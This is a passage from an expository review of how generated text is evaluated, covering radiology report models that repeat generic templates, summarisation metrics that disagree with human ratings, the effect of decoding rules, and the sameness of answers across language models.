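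A system that relied only on the relevant finding, and read it perfectly, would keep all its correct answers when the finding stayed the same and change them all when it differed. The table shows how often four of the systems changed their correct answers.

| System | Changed, same finding status | Changed, opposite finding status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
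| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma and Qwen used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that made those answers wrong. Mistral's answers depended on the image, but in a way that had little to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Its accuracy was still 59.7% on the questions about whether a finding was present, because the finding was present in about 60% of them.

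Lotfinia and colleagues also tested MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received only the question. It answered 55.3% of all 2,548 questions correctly, more than either Mistral or LLaVA-Med. On one block of 452 questions, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma, the most accurate of the five models that received both the image and the question. The correct answer to every question in that block was "yes", which the text-only model gave to most questions anyway.

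Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on patients with the finding and the accuracy on patients without it, so any constant answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50%, while Qwen scored 62.3% on the questions about whether a finding was present. A metric for whole reports could do the same by giving equal weight to patients with and without each disease.

### One normal report for hundreds of CT scans

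Chest CT scans are harder for a model to report on than X-rays, because the model has to find small abnormalities among millions of data points and has fewer reports to learn from. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four recent systems on CT-RATE, a public collection of more than 25,000 chest CT studies. They found that the systems tended to repeat a few generic reports, a failure they call template collapse.

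They compared these systems with CLarGen, their own design, which separates detection from writing. A classifier first estimates which of 18 findings are present. CLarGen then retrieves five reports from similar cases with matching findings, and a medical language model writes the report from the findings and the five examples. In the table, detection F1 combines precision and recall for the 18 findings and is unrelated to word F1. "Rare findings" are the least common quarter of findings.

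| System | BLEU | Detection F1 | Recall on rare findings | Scans with the system's most frequent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.277 | 0.189 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Reg2RG | 0.275 | 0.185 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| SAMF | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0% | 20.8% |
| HULU-Med | 0.239 | 0.194 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.486 | 62.8% | 1.8% |

CT-CHAT had the highest BLEU score and gave the same normal report for 452 of 1,564 scans. Radiologists' most common report appeared only 13 times. SAMF's output was even more repetitive, with six reports covering 80% of the scans.

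A system can vary its wording from patient to patient and still miss most of their abnormalities. Reg2RG and HULU-Med almost never gave two scans the same report, but their detection F1 was no better than CT-CHAT's. Reg2RG's reports were also the closest in meaning to a typical normal report, as measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts.

As a result, patients with uncommon conditions may get a fluent report that omits those conditions. In 112 of the scans, the radiologist had reported fluid around the heart. CT-CHAT mentioned it in about one of these cases, SAMF and Reg2RG in none, and CLarGen in 71% of them. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues warn that fluent text could also lead radiologists to check less carefully for rare findings that the system missed.

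BLEU was misleading for choosing among these five systems, since the one that detected by far the most findings had the lowest score. Five systems are too few to establish a general negative relationship, but Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment. When they gave the language model only the list of detected findings, with no example reports, BLEU fell to 0.002, while detection F1 was 0.408, about twice that of CT-CHAT. These reports named far more of the right conditions but didn't use the radiologists' usual phrases.

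The image encoder was not the main obstacle. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tried three encoders, and the F1 of a simple classifier on top of them rose from 0.385 with the weakest to 0.512 with the strongest. When they trained a conventional system to write reports from the same encoders, its F1 stayed between 0.184 and 0.193. The information was available, but the training objective, which rewards predicting the next word of mostly normal text, did little to make the system use it.

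CT-CHAT and many other recent CT systems connect an image encoder to a decoder-only language model. Architecture may play a part, but generic reports are clearly not limited to the older encoder-decoders that Pino and Babar and their colleagues tested.

CLarGen's improvement came with lower precision, 0.405 compared with CT-CHAT's 0.493. In a further analysis, CLarGen's reports contained an average of 5.25 findings per scan, compared with 3.43 in the reference labels. They included about two thirds of the labeled findings, so roughly three findings in an average report were false. F1 doesn't show whether a doctor would accept three false findings to get two correct ones.

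### Counting errors against a normal template

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) addressed this trade-off by counting both kinds of error. It uses a language model to split each report into individual findings, match them with those in the radiologist's report, and grade the differences. An error counts as significant if the finding needs at least follow-up or treatment, or if ruling it out answers the question that prompted the scan. The total includes significant findings that the report misses or contradicts, and significant claims that the radiologist's report does not support.

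They compared 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models, mostly with greedy decoding, against a fixed normal template for each dataset. They built each template from normal reports in the training data and used it for every patient. A radiologist might start from such a template anyway, so a model that makes more errors than the template may be of little help. The table shows some of the CT-RATE results, with the average number of significant errors per report.

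| Report | All significant errors | Missed or contradicted | Unsupported | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| nnFoundationViT | 1.91 | 1.34 | 0.57 | 0.398 |
| Empty report | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal template | 2.11 | 1.85 | 0.26 | 0.448 |
| CT-CHAT | 2.24 | 1.77 | 0.47 | 0.347 |
| BTB3D | 3.86 | 1.81 | 2.05 | 0.299 |

NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT were the only CT models to make fewer errors than the template, and only on CT-RATE. Across four datasets, 38 of the 41 results for CT models were significantly worse than the template's. On CT-RATE, the template also had a higher ROUGE-L score than every model, including these two. NV-Reason-CT made the fewest errors, but its ROUGE-L score was little more than half the template's.

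An empty report had about as many significant errors as the template, and so fewer than the reports from most CT models. These models found some real abnormalities but made even more unsupported claims, some of which had little to do with the scan. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist described a prostate. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the patients who had it according to the radiologist and in 49% of the others. Stock phrases in medical reports can therefore describe common abnormalities as well as normal findings.

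CT-CHAT's output depended only weakly on the scan in both audits, but the results differed. In Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' test, it detected only 21% of even the most common findings, while in this one it reported lung nodules in about 60% of patients, whether they had them or not. The audits may have used different prompts or versions of the model.

Chest X-ray models did better. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2 made between 2.08 and 2.28 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. Three models also beat the template on CheXpert Plus, although that test had only 62 patients. On Open-I, none of the ten models was significantly better than the template, which made 0.38 errors per report. The radiologists' reports in that test set contained only 0.65 significant findings on average, so models had little to find. This is probably part of the reason a constant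 report could match trained systems on Open-I, as Pino and Babar and their colleagues showed.

The CT results depend on how much a false claim matters compared with a missed finding. RadMatch counts them equally. If a false claim counted half as much, 7 of the 41 results would beat the template, and if it counted a quarter as much, 13 would, still a minority. A lower weight could make sense when a radiologist checks every claim against the scan, since deleting a false claim may be easier than noticing a missed finding.

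The error counts are also uncertain. When three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 reports, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but agreed that an error was significant in only 75 of 100 cases. Some unsupported claims may also be real findings that the original radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues calculated that for the best model to match the template, 43% of its unsupported claims would have to be acceptable on one dataset and 69% on the other. They did not measure whether starting from a model's draft saves radiologists time.

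## Results against larger decoder-only models

In 2022, people who compared news summaries mostly preferred GPT-3's to those of smaller, fine-tuned encoder-decoders, although GPT-3's scored much lower on overlap with the reference summaries. This disagreement could arise because overlap metrics are invalid, because the references are poor, or because GPT-3 writes in a different style from the references.

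### GPT-3's news summaries

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, BRIO and T0. The GPT-3 version was text-davinci-002, a decoder-only model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. BRIO was an encoder-decoder with well under a billion parameters, fine-tuned on news summaries. T0 was an encoder-decoder trained on many tasks, including news summarization, and its main version had 11 billion parameters.

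GPT-3 might have seen the standard test articles during training, so the researchers collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, whose articles also make up XSum, a dataset with one-sentence summaries. Three crowdworkers per article chose the best and worst summaries. They were given no definition of quality and could pick more than one summary as best or worst. The ROUGE scores come from 500 older articles per dataset.

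| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

For the BBC articles, the two rankings are exact opposites. GPT-3's ROUGE scores were even lower than those earlier papers reported for copying an article's first three sentences. Raters clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, but all three chose its summary for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one chose BRIO's for more than 60% of the CNN articles.

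However, BRIO's summaries weren't generic. For CNN articles, they contained 12.9 names, dates and similar details per 100 words, compared with 10.5 in GPT-3's. Goyal and colleagues describe GPT-3's summaries as less specific but with better coverage of the article. If anything, people preferred the less detailed summaries, so the study does not show that they prefer specific text to stock phrases.

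For around 30% of the BBC articles, BRIO produced a very poor summary, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". XSum uses each article's first sentence as the reference and removes it from the input, so the BBC version of BRIO had never learned to summarise complete articles. The researchers replaced these summaries with better ones from further down BRIO's beam of 10, or removed the article's first sentence and ran the model again. BRIO would presumably have done even worse without these replacements.

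### References that people rate poorly

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate the references too. They tested ten decoder-only models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters and two fine-tuned encoder-decoders, BRIO and Pegasus. Three crowdworkers rated each summary of 100 articles from CNN/DM (CNN and the Daily Mail) and 100 from XSum. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that the article supports, and relevance is rated from 1 to 5. "Instruct Davinci" is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after post-training.

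| Summaries | Faithfulness, CNN/DM | Relevance, CNN/DM | Faithfulness, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |
| Original GPT-3, no examples | 0.76 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 3.52 |
| Original GPT-3, five examples | 0.99 | 4.34 | 0.69 | 4.03 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 3.89 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| References | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |

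The references, which were not written as summaries of the whole article, were worse than the output of nearly every system. CNN/DM's references are the bullet points that accompany its articles, and an XSum reference can contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. A system can get a high ROUGE score on XSum by learning to add such facts, whether or not they are true. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when it was given five XSum references as examples.

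The larger model did not always score higher. Without examples, the original GPT-3 had far lower relevance scores than Pegasus, and the smallest version gave only empty outputs in one of the tests. The fine-tuned models were also more coherent than Instruct Davinci on XSum (4.73 for Pegasus, against 4.41), although Instruct Davinci reached 4.83 with five examples.

Zhang and colleagues compared the metrics with the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On CNN/DM, the tau between ROUGE-L and the relevance ratings was 0.72, so the two rankings put about 86% of the pairs of systems in the same order. On XSum, the tau between ROUGE-L and the faithfulness ratings was −0.27, so the two rankings put almost two thirds of the pairs in opposite orders.

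The researchers then paid six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words. Raters found 93% of these summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references. When the researchers recalculated ROUGE-L for XSum using the new summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. Since the metric stayed the same, this is good evidence that the references caused much of the disagreement.

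Poor references are only part of the explanation, though. On CNN/DM, where the references were better, the fine-tuned models still scored higher on ROUGE-L than decoder-only models that people rated at least as highly. Among the decoder-only models, a difference of more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L usually came with a difference in human ratings, so ROUGE was more informative for comparing systems of the same kind.

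Goyal and colleagues also tested metrics that compare the summary only with the article, and none matched the human ranking on both datasets. Bad references can't directly lower these scores, but some of the metrics had been trained on the same references, and researchers had tested the others only on the output of fine-tuned models.

### Temperatures close to zero

The larger models in these studies sampled with little randomness, so the results are not a real comparison between argmax decoding and sampling. Zhang and colleagues used a beam of 5 for BRIO and Pegasus and a temperature of 0.3 for the decoder-only models. In the earlier example about the dinner invitation, this temperature would raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.70 and lower that of "Blue" from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,500. Goyal and colleagues list their prompts but give no temperature for GPT-3.

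Later studies often used no sampling. Liu and Demberg (2023), in *ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text*, ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy search. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of this large translation contest did the same for all the language models they added themselves.

These results show that a large model can write good summaries with a decoding rule close to greedy search, but they can't show that sampling makes text better. The larger models also had different training and often a different prompt, so separating the causes requires other experiments.

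### Sentences from knowledge graphs

The largest gap in overlap scores comes from a task in which the input leaves little choice of content. In WebNLG, a system receives a few facts from a knowledge graph, such as "Abner W. Sibal, battles, World War II", and must put them into sentences. Yuan and Färber (2023), in *Evaluating Generative Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) the 1,862 test inputs with the instruction "Generate text from graph:" and no examples. They compared the results with published scores for T5-large (about 770 million parameters) and BART-large (about 400 million), both encoder-decoders fine-tuned on WebNLG. Besides BLEU and METEOR, the table gives chrF++, which mainly counts shared character sequences.

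| Model | BLEU | METEOR | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 59.70 | 44.18 | 75.40 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned | 54.72 | 42.23 | 72.29 |
| GPT-3 | 20.36 | 26.95 | 57.95 |
| ChatGPT | 11.08 | 23.89 | 48.75 |

T5's BLEU score was almost three times GPT-3's, but its chrF++ was only 1.3 times as high. BLEU depends on matching runs of up to four words, so part of the gap probably comes from different phrasing. For example, one reference describes Joseph Stalin as "a commander in World War II in which Abner W Sibal also fought". The paraphrase "Abner W Sibal fought in World War II, and one of its commanders was Joseph Stalin" is correct, but its BLEU score against the full reference sentence is only 26 on the table's scale.

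The two larger models also made mistakes on this input. GPT-3 wrote that Sibal "was one of the battles fought during the war". ChatGPT produced about 270 words, in which Sibal commands troops and Stalin recognises his critical role in the victory. Nothing in the input supports this, and much of the text, such as the claim that Sibal "answered the call to serve his country", would suit almost any soldier. Here the larger decoder-only model wrote the generic text, and it deserved its low BLEU score. With a 16-word reference, at most 6% of the words in a 270-word output can match.

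Yuan and Färber chose this example to illustrate errors, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But they do say that ChatGPT scored below GPT-3 mainly because it wrote longer texts and invented facts. On a second dataset, where the task is to write a scientific abstract from a title and a graph, ChatGPT (10.57 BLEU) did slightly better than GPT-3 (8.34), but both were again well below the fine-tuned models, BART (23.65) and T5 (22.15).

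Without human ratings, a gap of 39 BLEU points on WebNLG shows mainly that fine-tuning taught T5 how the references express these facts. To find out which texts are better, raters would have to check whether each output contains every fact in the input and nothing else. T5 might well win that comparison too, but we can't infer the margin from BLEU.

### Style, length and wording

The output with the highest expected score depends on who writes the references. If the references are CNN's bullet points, that output will resemble a typical set of bullet points, so a model trained on thousands of them has an advantage over one given only a one-line instruction. A low score then shows that the model writes differently from the references, which may or may not matter to the reader.

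A model can have a large advantage in ROUGE on datasets it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues calculated ROUGE on four datasets. T0 had been trained on three of them, and on those its ROUGE-L score was between 4 and 15 points higher than GPT-3's. On the fourth, Newsroom, T0 scored 21.4 and GPT-3 scored 22.2. Pegasus, which had been trained on Newsroom's own summaries, scored 35.7.

ChatGPT's scores also rose sharply once it had access to reference summaries. Liu and Demberg had it summarise articles from the scientific journal eLife. They reported a ROUGE-1 score, which counts single shared words, of 25.5 without examples and 47.9 after "few-shot learning" on a sample of the dataset. A fine-tuned model scored 48.7. It is unclear whether the few-shot step only added examples to the prompt, because a later passage suggests that it changed the model's parameters. The researchers may also have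 calculated the two sets of scores differently, since ROUGE-L was about half of ROUGE-1 without examples and almost 90% of it after few-shot learning. The increase is therefore only rough evidence for the effect of style.

Length explains little of the 21-point ROUGE-1 gap between GPT-3 and BRIO on XSum, although a difference in length can lower an overlap score even when the content is the same. The references average 23.2 words. For the new BBC articles, GPT-3's summaries averaged 27.7 words and BRIO's 20.2. If a summary of 27.7 words contained every word of a 23.2-word reference, its F1 would be 2 × 23.2 / (27.7 + 23.2) = 0.91. The highest possible F1 for a summary of BRIO's length is 0.93. Length alone would therefore lower GPT-3's score by about two points relative to BRIO's.

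Length doesn't seem to explain the human preferences. GPT-3's summaries were nine words longer than BRIO's for CNN, but the difference in length correlated only weakly with the difference in votes (0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC).

Unfamiliar wording is a better explanation on XSum, but the unfamiliar words were in the references. About 36% of the words in XSum references don't appear in the article, compared with 25% in BRIO's summaries of the new BBC articles and 16% in GPT-3's. Because GPT-3 stayed closer to the article's wording, its summaries were less likely to match such references. BRIO had learned to produce summaries more like the references, which made them somewhat less accurate. When raters chose BRIO's BBC summaries as the worst, they often cited misleading or incorrect information.

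### When the preferences are the problem

Calling a metric invalid because people prefer text with lower overlap also assumes that people prefer the better text, and an earlier experiment casts some doubt on this assumption. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained two versions of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, a decoder-only model, one on reference summaries and the other on 60,000 human choices between summaries. Both sampled at a temperature of 0.5 for news and 0.7 for Reddit posts, so neither architecture nor decoding can explain the differences in the table. The ROUGE score is an average of three variants.

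| Measure | News, references | News, preferences | Reddit, references | Reddit, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 31.1 | 28.7 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Preferred by raters | 20% | 80% | 3% | 97% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 19 | 29 | 8 | 26 |

The preferred model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. This made its summaries more accurate, an advantage that ROUGE did not measure. But raters liked the first three sentences of the source even more than the model's summaries, and preferred them to the human-written references in 89% of cases for news and 97% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The raters who judged the final summaries came from the same company as those whose choices trained the model, so the model could have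 learned their habits.

Raters can also disagree so much that an average preference means little. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between Instruct Davinci's summaries and those of the freelance writers, the votes split evenly, and the raters agreed with each other hardly more than by chance. One rater had also worked as a writer and paraphrased a lot, but chose Instruct Davinci's more heavily copied summaries 57% of the time.

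### Human ratings from 2025 and 2026

With better references and newer models, people have preferred the references. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, including long documents, science news and legal texts in 24 languages. Three crowdworkers ranked each model's summary and a human reference without knowing which was which. The reference beat each model in 66% to 90% of cases. Raters found the references more informative and faithful, but they rated GPT and Claude higher on coherence. The references' lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew when they were freshly written, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and it also held at other temperatures.

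Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured language models because raters gave a single overall judgement, in which fluent writing can hide missing information. That may be part of the reason, but their own raters also ranked the human summaries higher overall. Zhang and colleagues had collected separate ratings for faithfulness and relevance, and Instruct Davinci beat the references on both. The quality of the references seems more likely to explain the different results. The 2026 study included no encoder-decoders, so it doesn't show how they compare with current models.

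Translation contests still include some encoder-decoder models. In the 2025 contest, professional annotators judged systems on 15 language pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the winners for 14 of them. The organisers' only encoder-decoder was NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 3.3 billion parameters. Its best result was 8th to 10th, for English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. For that pair it beat COILD-BHO, a decoder-only system with 7 billion parameters, which came 13th to 15th even though its developers had trained it further. *FiRE* (2026), which collected human comparisons of translations into Chinese, also describes an NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters as weaker than all five other systems. One of those had 13 billion parameters and another had 72 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

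Rankings by metrics and by people also diverged among decoder-only models. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the 2025 contest's automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues found that it did considerably worse than the top systems in the human evaluation. The automatic ranking used trained metrics and model judges, so the problem isn't limited to metrics that count shared words. Before the human results were available, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that such scores may favour systems that use a metric to choose among several candidates.

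The quality of the contest's human translations varied widely between languages. The Icelandic reference was alone in first place, 20 points ahead of Gemini, while the Serbian one was in the fourth group. A Serbian output could therefore differ from the reference because it was better. According to WMT (2026), any references in the contest's 2026 task for testing metrics are machine translations that people have corrected or that an automatic process has selected and checked. An overlap metric could then favour systems similar to the one that produced the reference.

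Fine-tuned encoder-decoders still lead some comparisons that use only automatic scores. In *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models* (2026), Pegasus-large scored best on most measures of whether the names and terms in a generated title match those in the source or the real title. The comparison included GPT-3.5, the only model the researchers had not fine-tuned on the dataset. As with WebNLG, training on the same kind of text as the references may explain part of the lead.

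## Separating architecture, size, training and decoding

In the summarisation studies, GPT-3 and BRIO differed in architecture, size, training and decoding, so we cannot tell from the results which of the four makes text generic. Decoding is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can run one trained model with several decoding rules. They would have to train two models with different architectures, but the same size and training data, to isolate architecture, which takes far more compute.

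### One model under several decoding rules

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a decoder-only model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web texts. One opening described scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With a beam of 32, the model began a sentence about a published study and then kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Top-p sampling largely avoided both problems, and its text came closest to human writing in average probability per token. Beam search text was more probable than human writing, and plain sampling text was less probable.

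These failures are mostly repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time the text repeats it. One of their examples, which gets stuck on a Mexican university, is repetitive but not generic, since it would fit few other inputs. Another looks more generic, because beam search repeated a phrase about the state of the art in computer vision where a human writer had gone on to review computer power supplies. They also warn that top-k sampling with a small k can make text generic, since it keeps only the most common nouns at points where hundreds may be reasonable.

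GPT-2 Large and a version with twice as many parameters both ended the unicorn text immediately with a beam size of 64 or more. This resembles the empty outputs that Yoshida and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B, another decoder-only model.

Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared eight decoding rules on five tasks. The table gives some of their results. Five people rated each summary and dialogue reply on an eight-point scale. The last column shows how many stories ended in a phrase that repeated at least three times.

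| Decoding rule | Summaries (BART), rating | Dialogue (DialoGPT), rating | German–English translation, BLEU | Stories (GPT-2 medium) stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 3.67 | 4.66 | 40.1 | 98.5% |
| Beam of 10 | 5.18 | 4.46 | 41.2 | 88.0% |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 3.71 | 3.82 | 40.8 | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.28 | 4.23 | 27.6 | 0.5% |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 29.4 | 5.7% |
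| Plain sampling | 1.83 | 3.33 | 17.4 | 0.1% |

Wiher and colleagues found that beam search was clearly better for summaries and useless for stories. Architecture can't fully explain such differences, because DialoGPT and GPT-2 are both decoder-only, yet greedy search worked well for DialoGPT's replies and failed almost every time for GPT-2's stories. The task is a likely reason, since a short reply leaves little room for a loop. But the study used a different model for nearly every task, so the training data could also be responsible.

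Their ratings provide little evidence about stock phrases. The criteria included fluency, accuracy and how well a reply fits the conversation, but not specificity, so "I don't know" can do well on every criterion.

In a newer model, the decoding rule made little measurable difference to dialogue. *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma, 2024) compared real turns in human conversations with turns written by two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using politeness, empathy, length and three other measures. Beam search with a beam of 2 came 3.8% closer to the human turns than greedy search did, and with a beam of 6 it was 2.3% further away than greedy search. However, sampling with k = 1 scored 1.6% better than greedy search, even though the two rules are identical. Differences of a few per cent in this study may therefore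 be noise.

### A minimum length for an encoder-decoder

In *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2021) challenged the view that beam search is unsuitable for conversation. Their chatbot, BlenderBot, is an encoder-decoder trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on smaller sets of conversations chosen to show personality, knowledge and empathy. It used a beam size of 10. The important change was to forbid the end marker until a reply had at least 20 tokens.

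To choose this minimum length, Roller and colleagues had the 2.7-billion-parameter model talk to itself and asked people which version they would rather talk to. A minimum of 5 tokens made almost no difference (52% to 48%). People preferred a minimum of 10 tokens to unrestricted beam search in 68% of comparisons, a minimum of 20 in 83%, and a minimum of 40 in 82%.

They then collected conversations between people and several chatbots. In the table, the third column shows how often raters would rather talk to the chatbot than to a person whose conversation they had also read. The last column shows how often raters thought the chatbot sounded more human than Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.

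| Chatbot | Minimum length | Preferred to a person | More human than Meena |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, 345 million | none | 24% | 27% |
| DialoGPT, 345 million | 20 | 34% | 47% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | none | 21% | 46% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 20 | 49% | 65% |
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 20 | 42% | 59% |
| BlenderBot, 9.4 billion | 20 | 45% | 66% |
| Meena | – | 28% | – |

The minimum length helped both architectures. Without it, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot did slightly worse against people than DialoGPT, a decoder-only model about an eighth of its size. With it, BlenderBot did almost as well as people. This decoding setting therefore mattered more here than the difference between the models.

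BlenderBot and Meena are both encoder-decoders, so BlenderBot's win doesn't show whether encoder-decoders outperform decoder-only models. Roller and colleagues roughly copied Meena's layout, giving BlenderBot two encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The two chatbots differed in training data and decoding. Meena sampled several replies and kept the most probable one.

The comparison with DialoGPT is across architectures. With the same minimum length, even the smallest BlenderBot, which has a quarter of DialoGPT's parameters, did better. Size can't explain that, but training might, since all of DialoGPT's training conversations came from Reddit, while BlenderBot was also trained on the smaller, selected datasets. Roller and colleagues didn't train a decoder-only model on BlenderBot's data, which would have settled whether the difference came from architecture or training.

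It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from more specific replies. The minimum length raised the average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, so the search usually stopped soon after reaching it. A minimum length prevents the reply "I don't know", but a longer reply can still consist of stock phrases. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. Raters judged each short conversation separately, so they could hardly notice a phrase that the chatbot used with everyone.

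Roller and colleagues compared their final beam-search settings with Meena's sampling method on the same BlenderBot model. Raters split 48% to 52%, which was not a significant difference. Beam search can thus compete with sampling in conversation if something prevents it from stopping early.

*Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022) compares architectures on one task, writing replies that argue against hateful messages. The encoder-decoders BART and T5 did best with sampling that combines top-k and top-p, at least in human ratings for BART, and so did the decoder-only DialoGPT. In Wiher and colleagues' experiment, BART did best with beam search when summarising news. This suggests that the best decoding rule depends more on the task than on the architecture, although the BART models in the two studies were also trained on different data.

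In the counter-speech study, a fifth model, built from BERT and decoded with beam search, came first or second on every human rating except specificity, which is directly relevant to generic text.

### Similar answers from random samples

Language models can give similar answers even under sampling, so argmax decoding is probably not the only cause of sameness. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers per request from each model, at temperature 1 and with p = 0.9. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between answers, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

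Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference for the scale. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20%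 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even at temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less probable than the top one. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Much of the measured similarity thus comes from answering the same request, but some excess remains. Schaeffer and colleagues could not say whether people would show the same excess. They started collecting human answers but abandoned them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

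They also re-examined the best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. One idea dominated, and the many others were each rare. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

This is low variety, which differs from generic output as defined earlier, because a river metaphor that answers a request about time would be wrong for a request about iPhone cases. Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline offers some evidence against generic answers. Two answers from the same model to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.111, barely above the 0.109 for answers from two different models. Old dialogue systems that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored far higher. However, a measure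 of similarity in meaning may miss shared phrasing such as "Elevate your", which could introduce almost any product.

### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. Each model had eight attempts at each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", at temperature 1. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. Asked to pick any word at all, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of answers.

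This study includes a human comparison for 20 of the categories, using psychologists' records of the first example that American students gave. The most common answer averaged 36% among the students and 69% among the models, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. The comparison is rough because the students answered around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could, but the procedure alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

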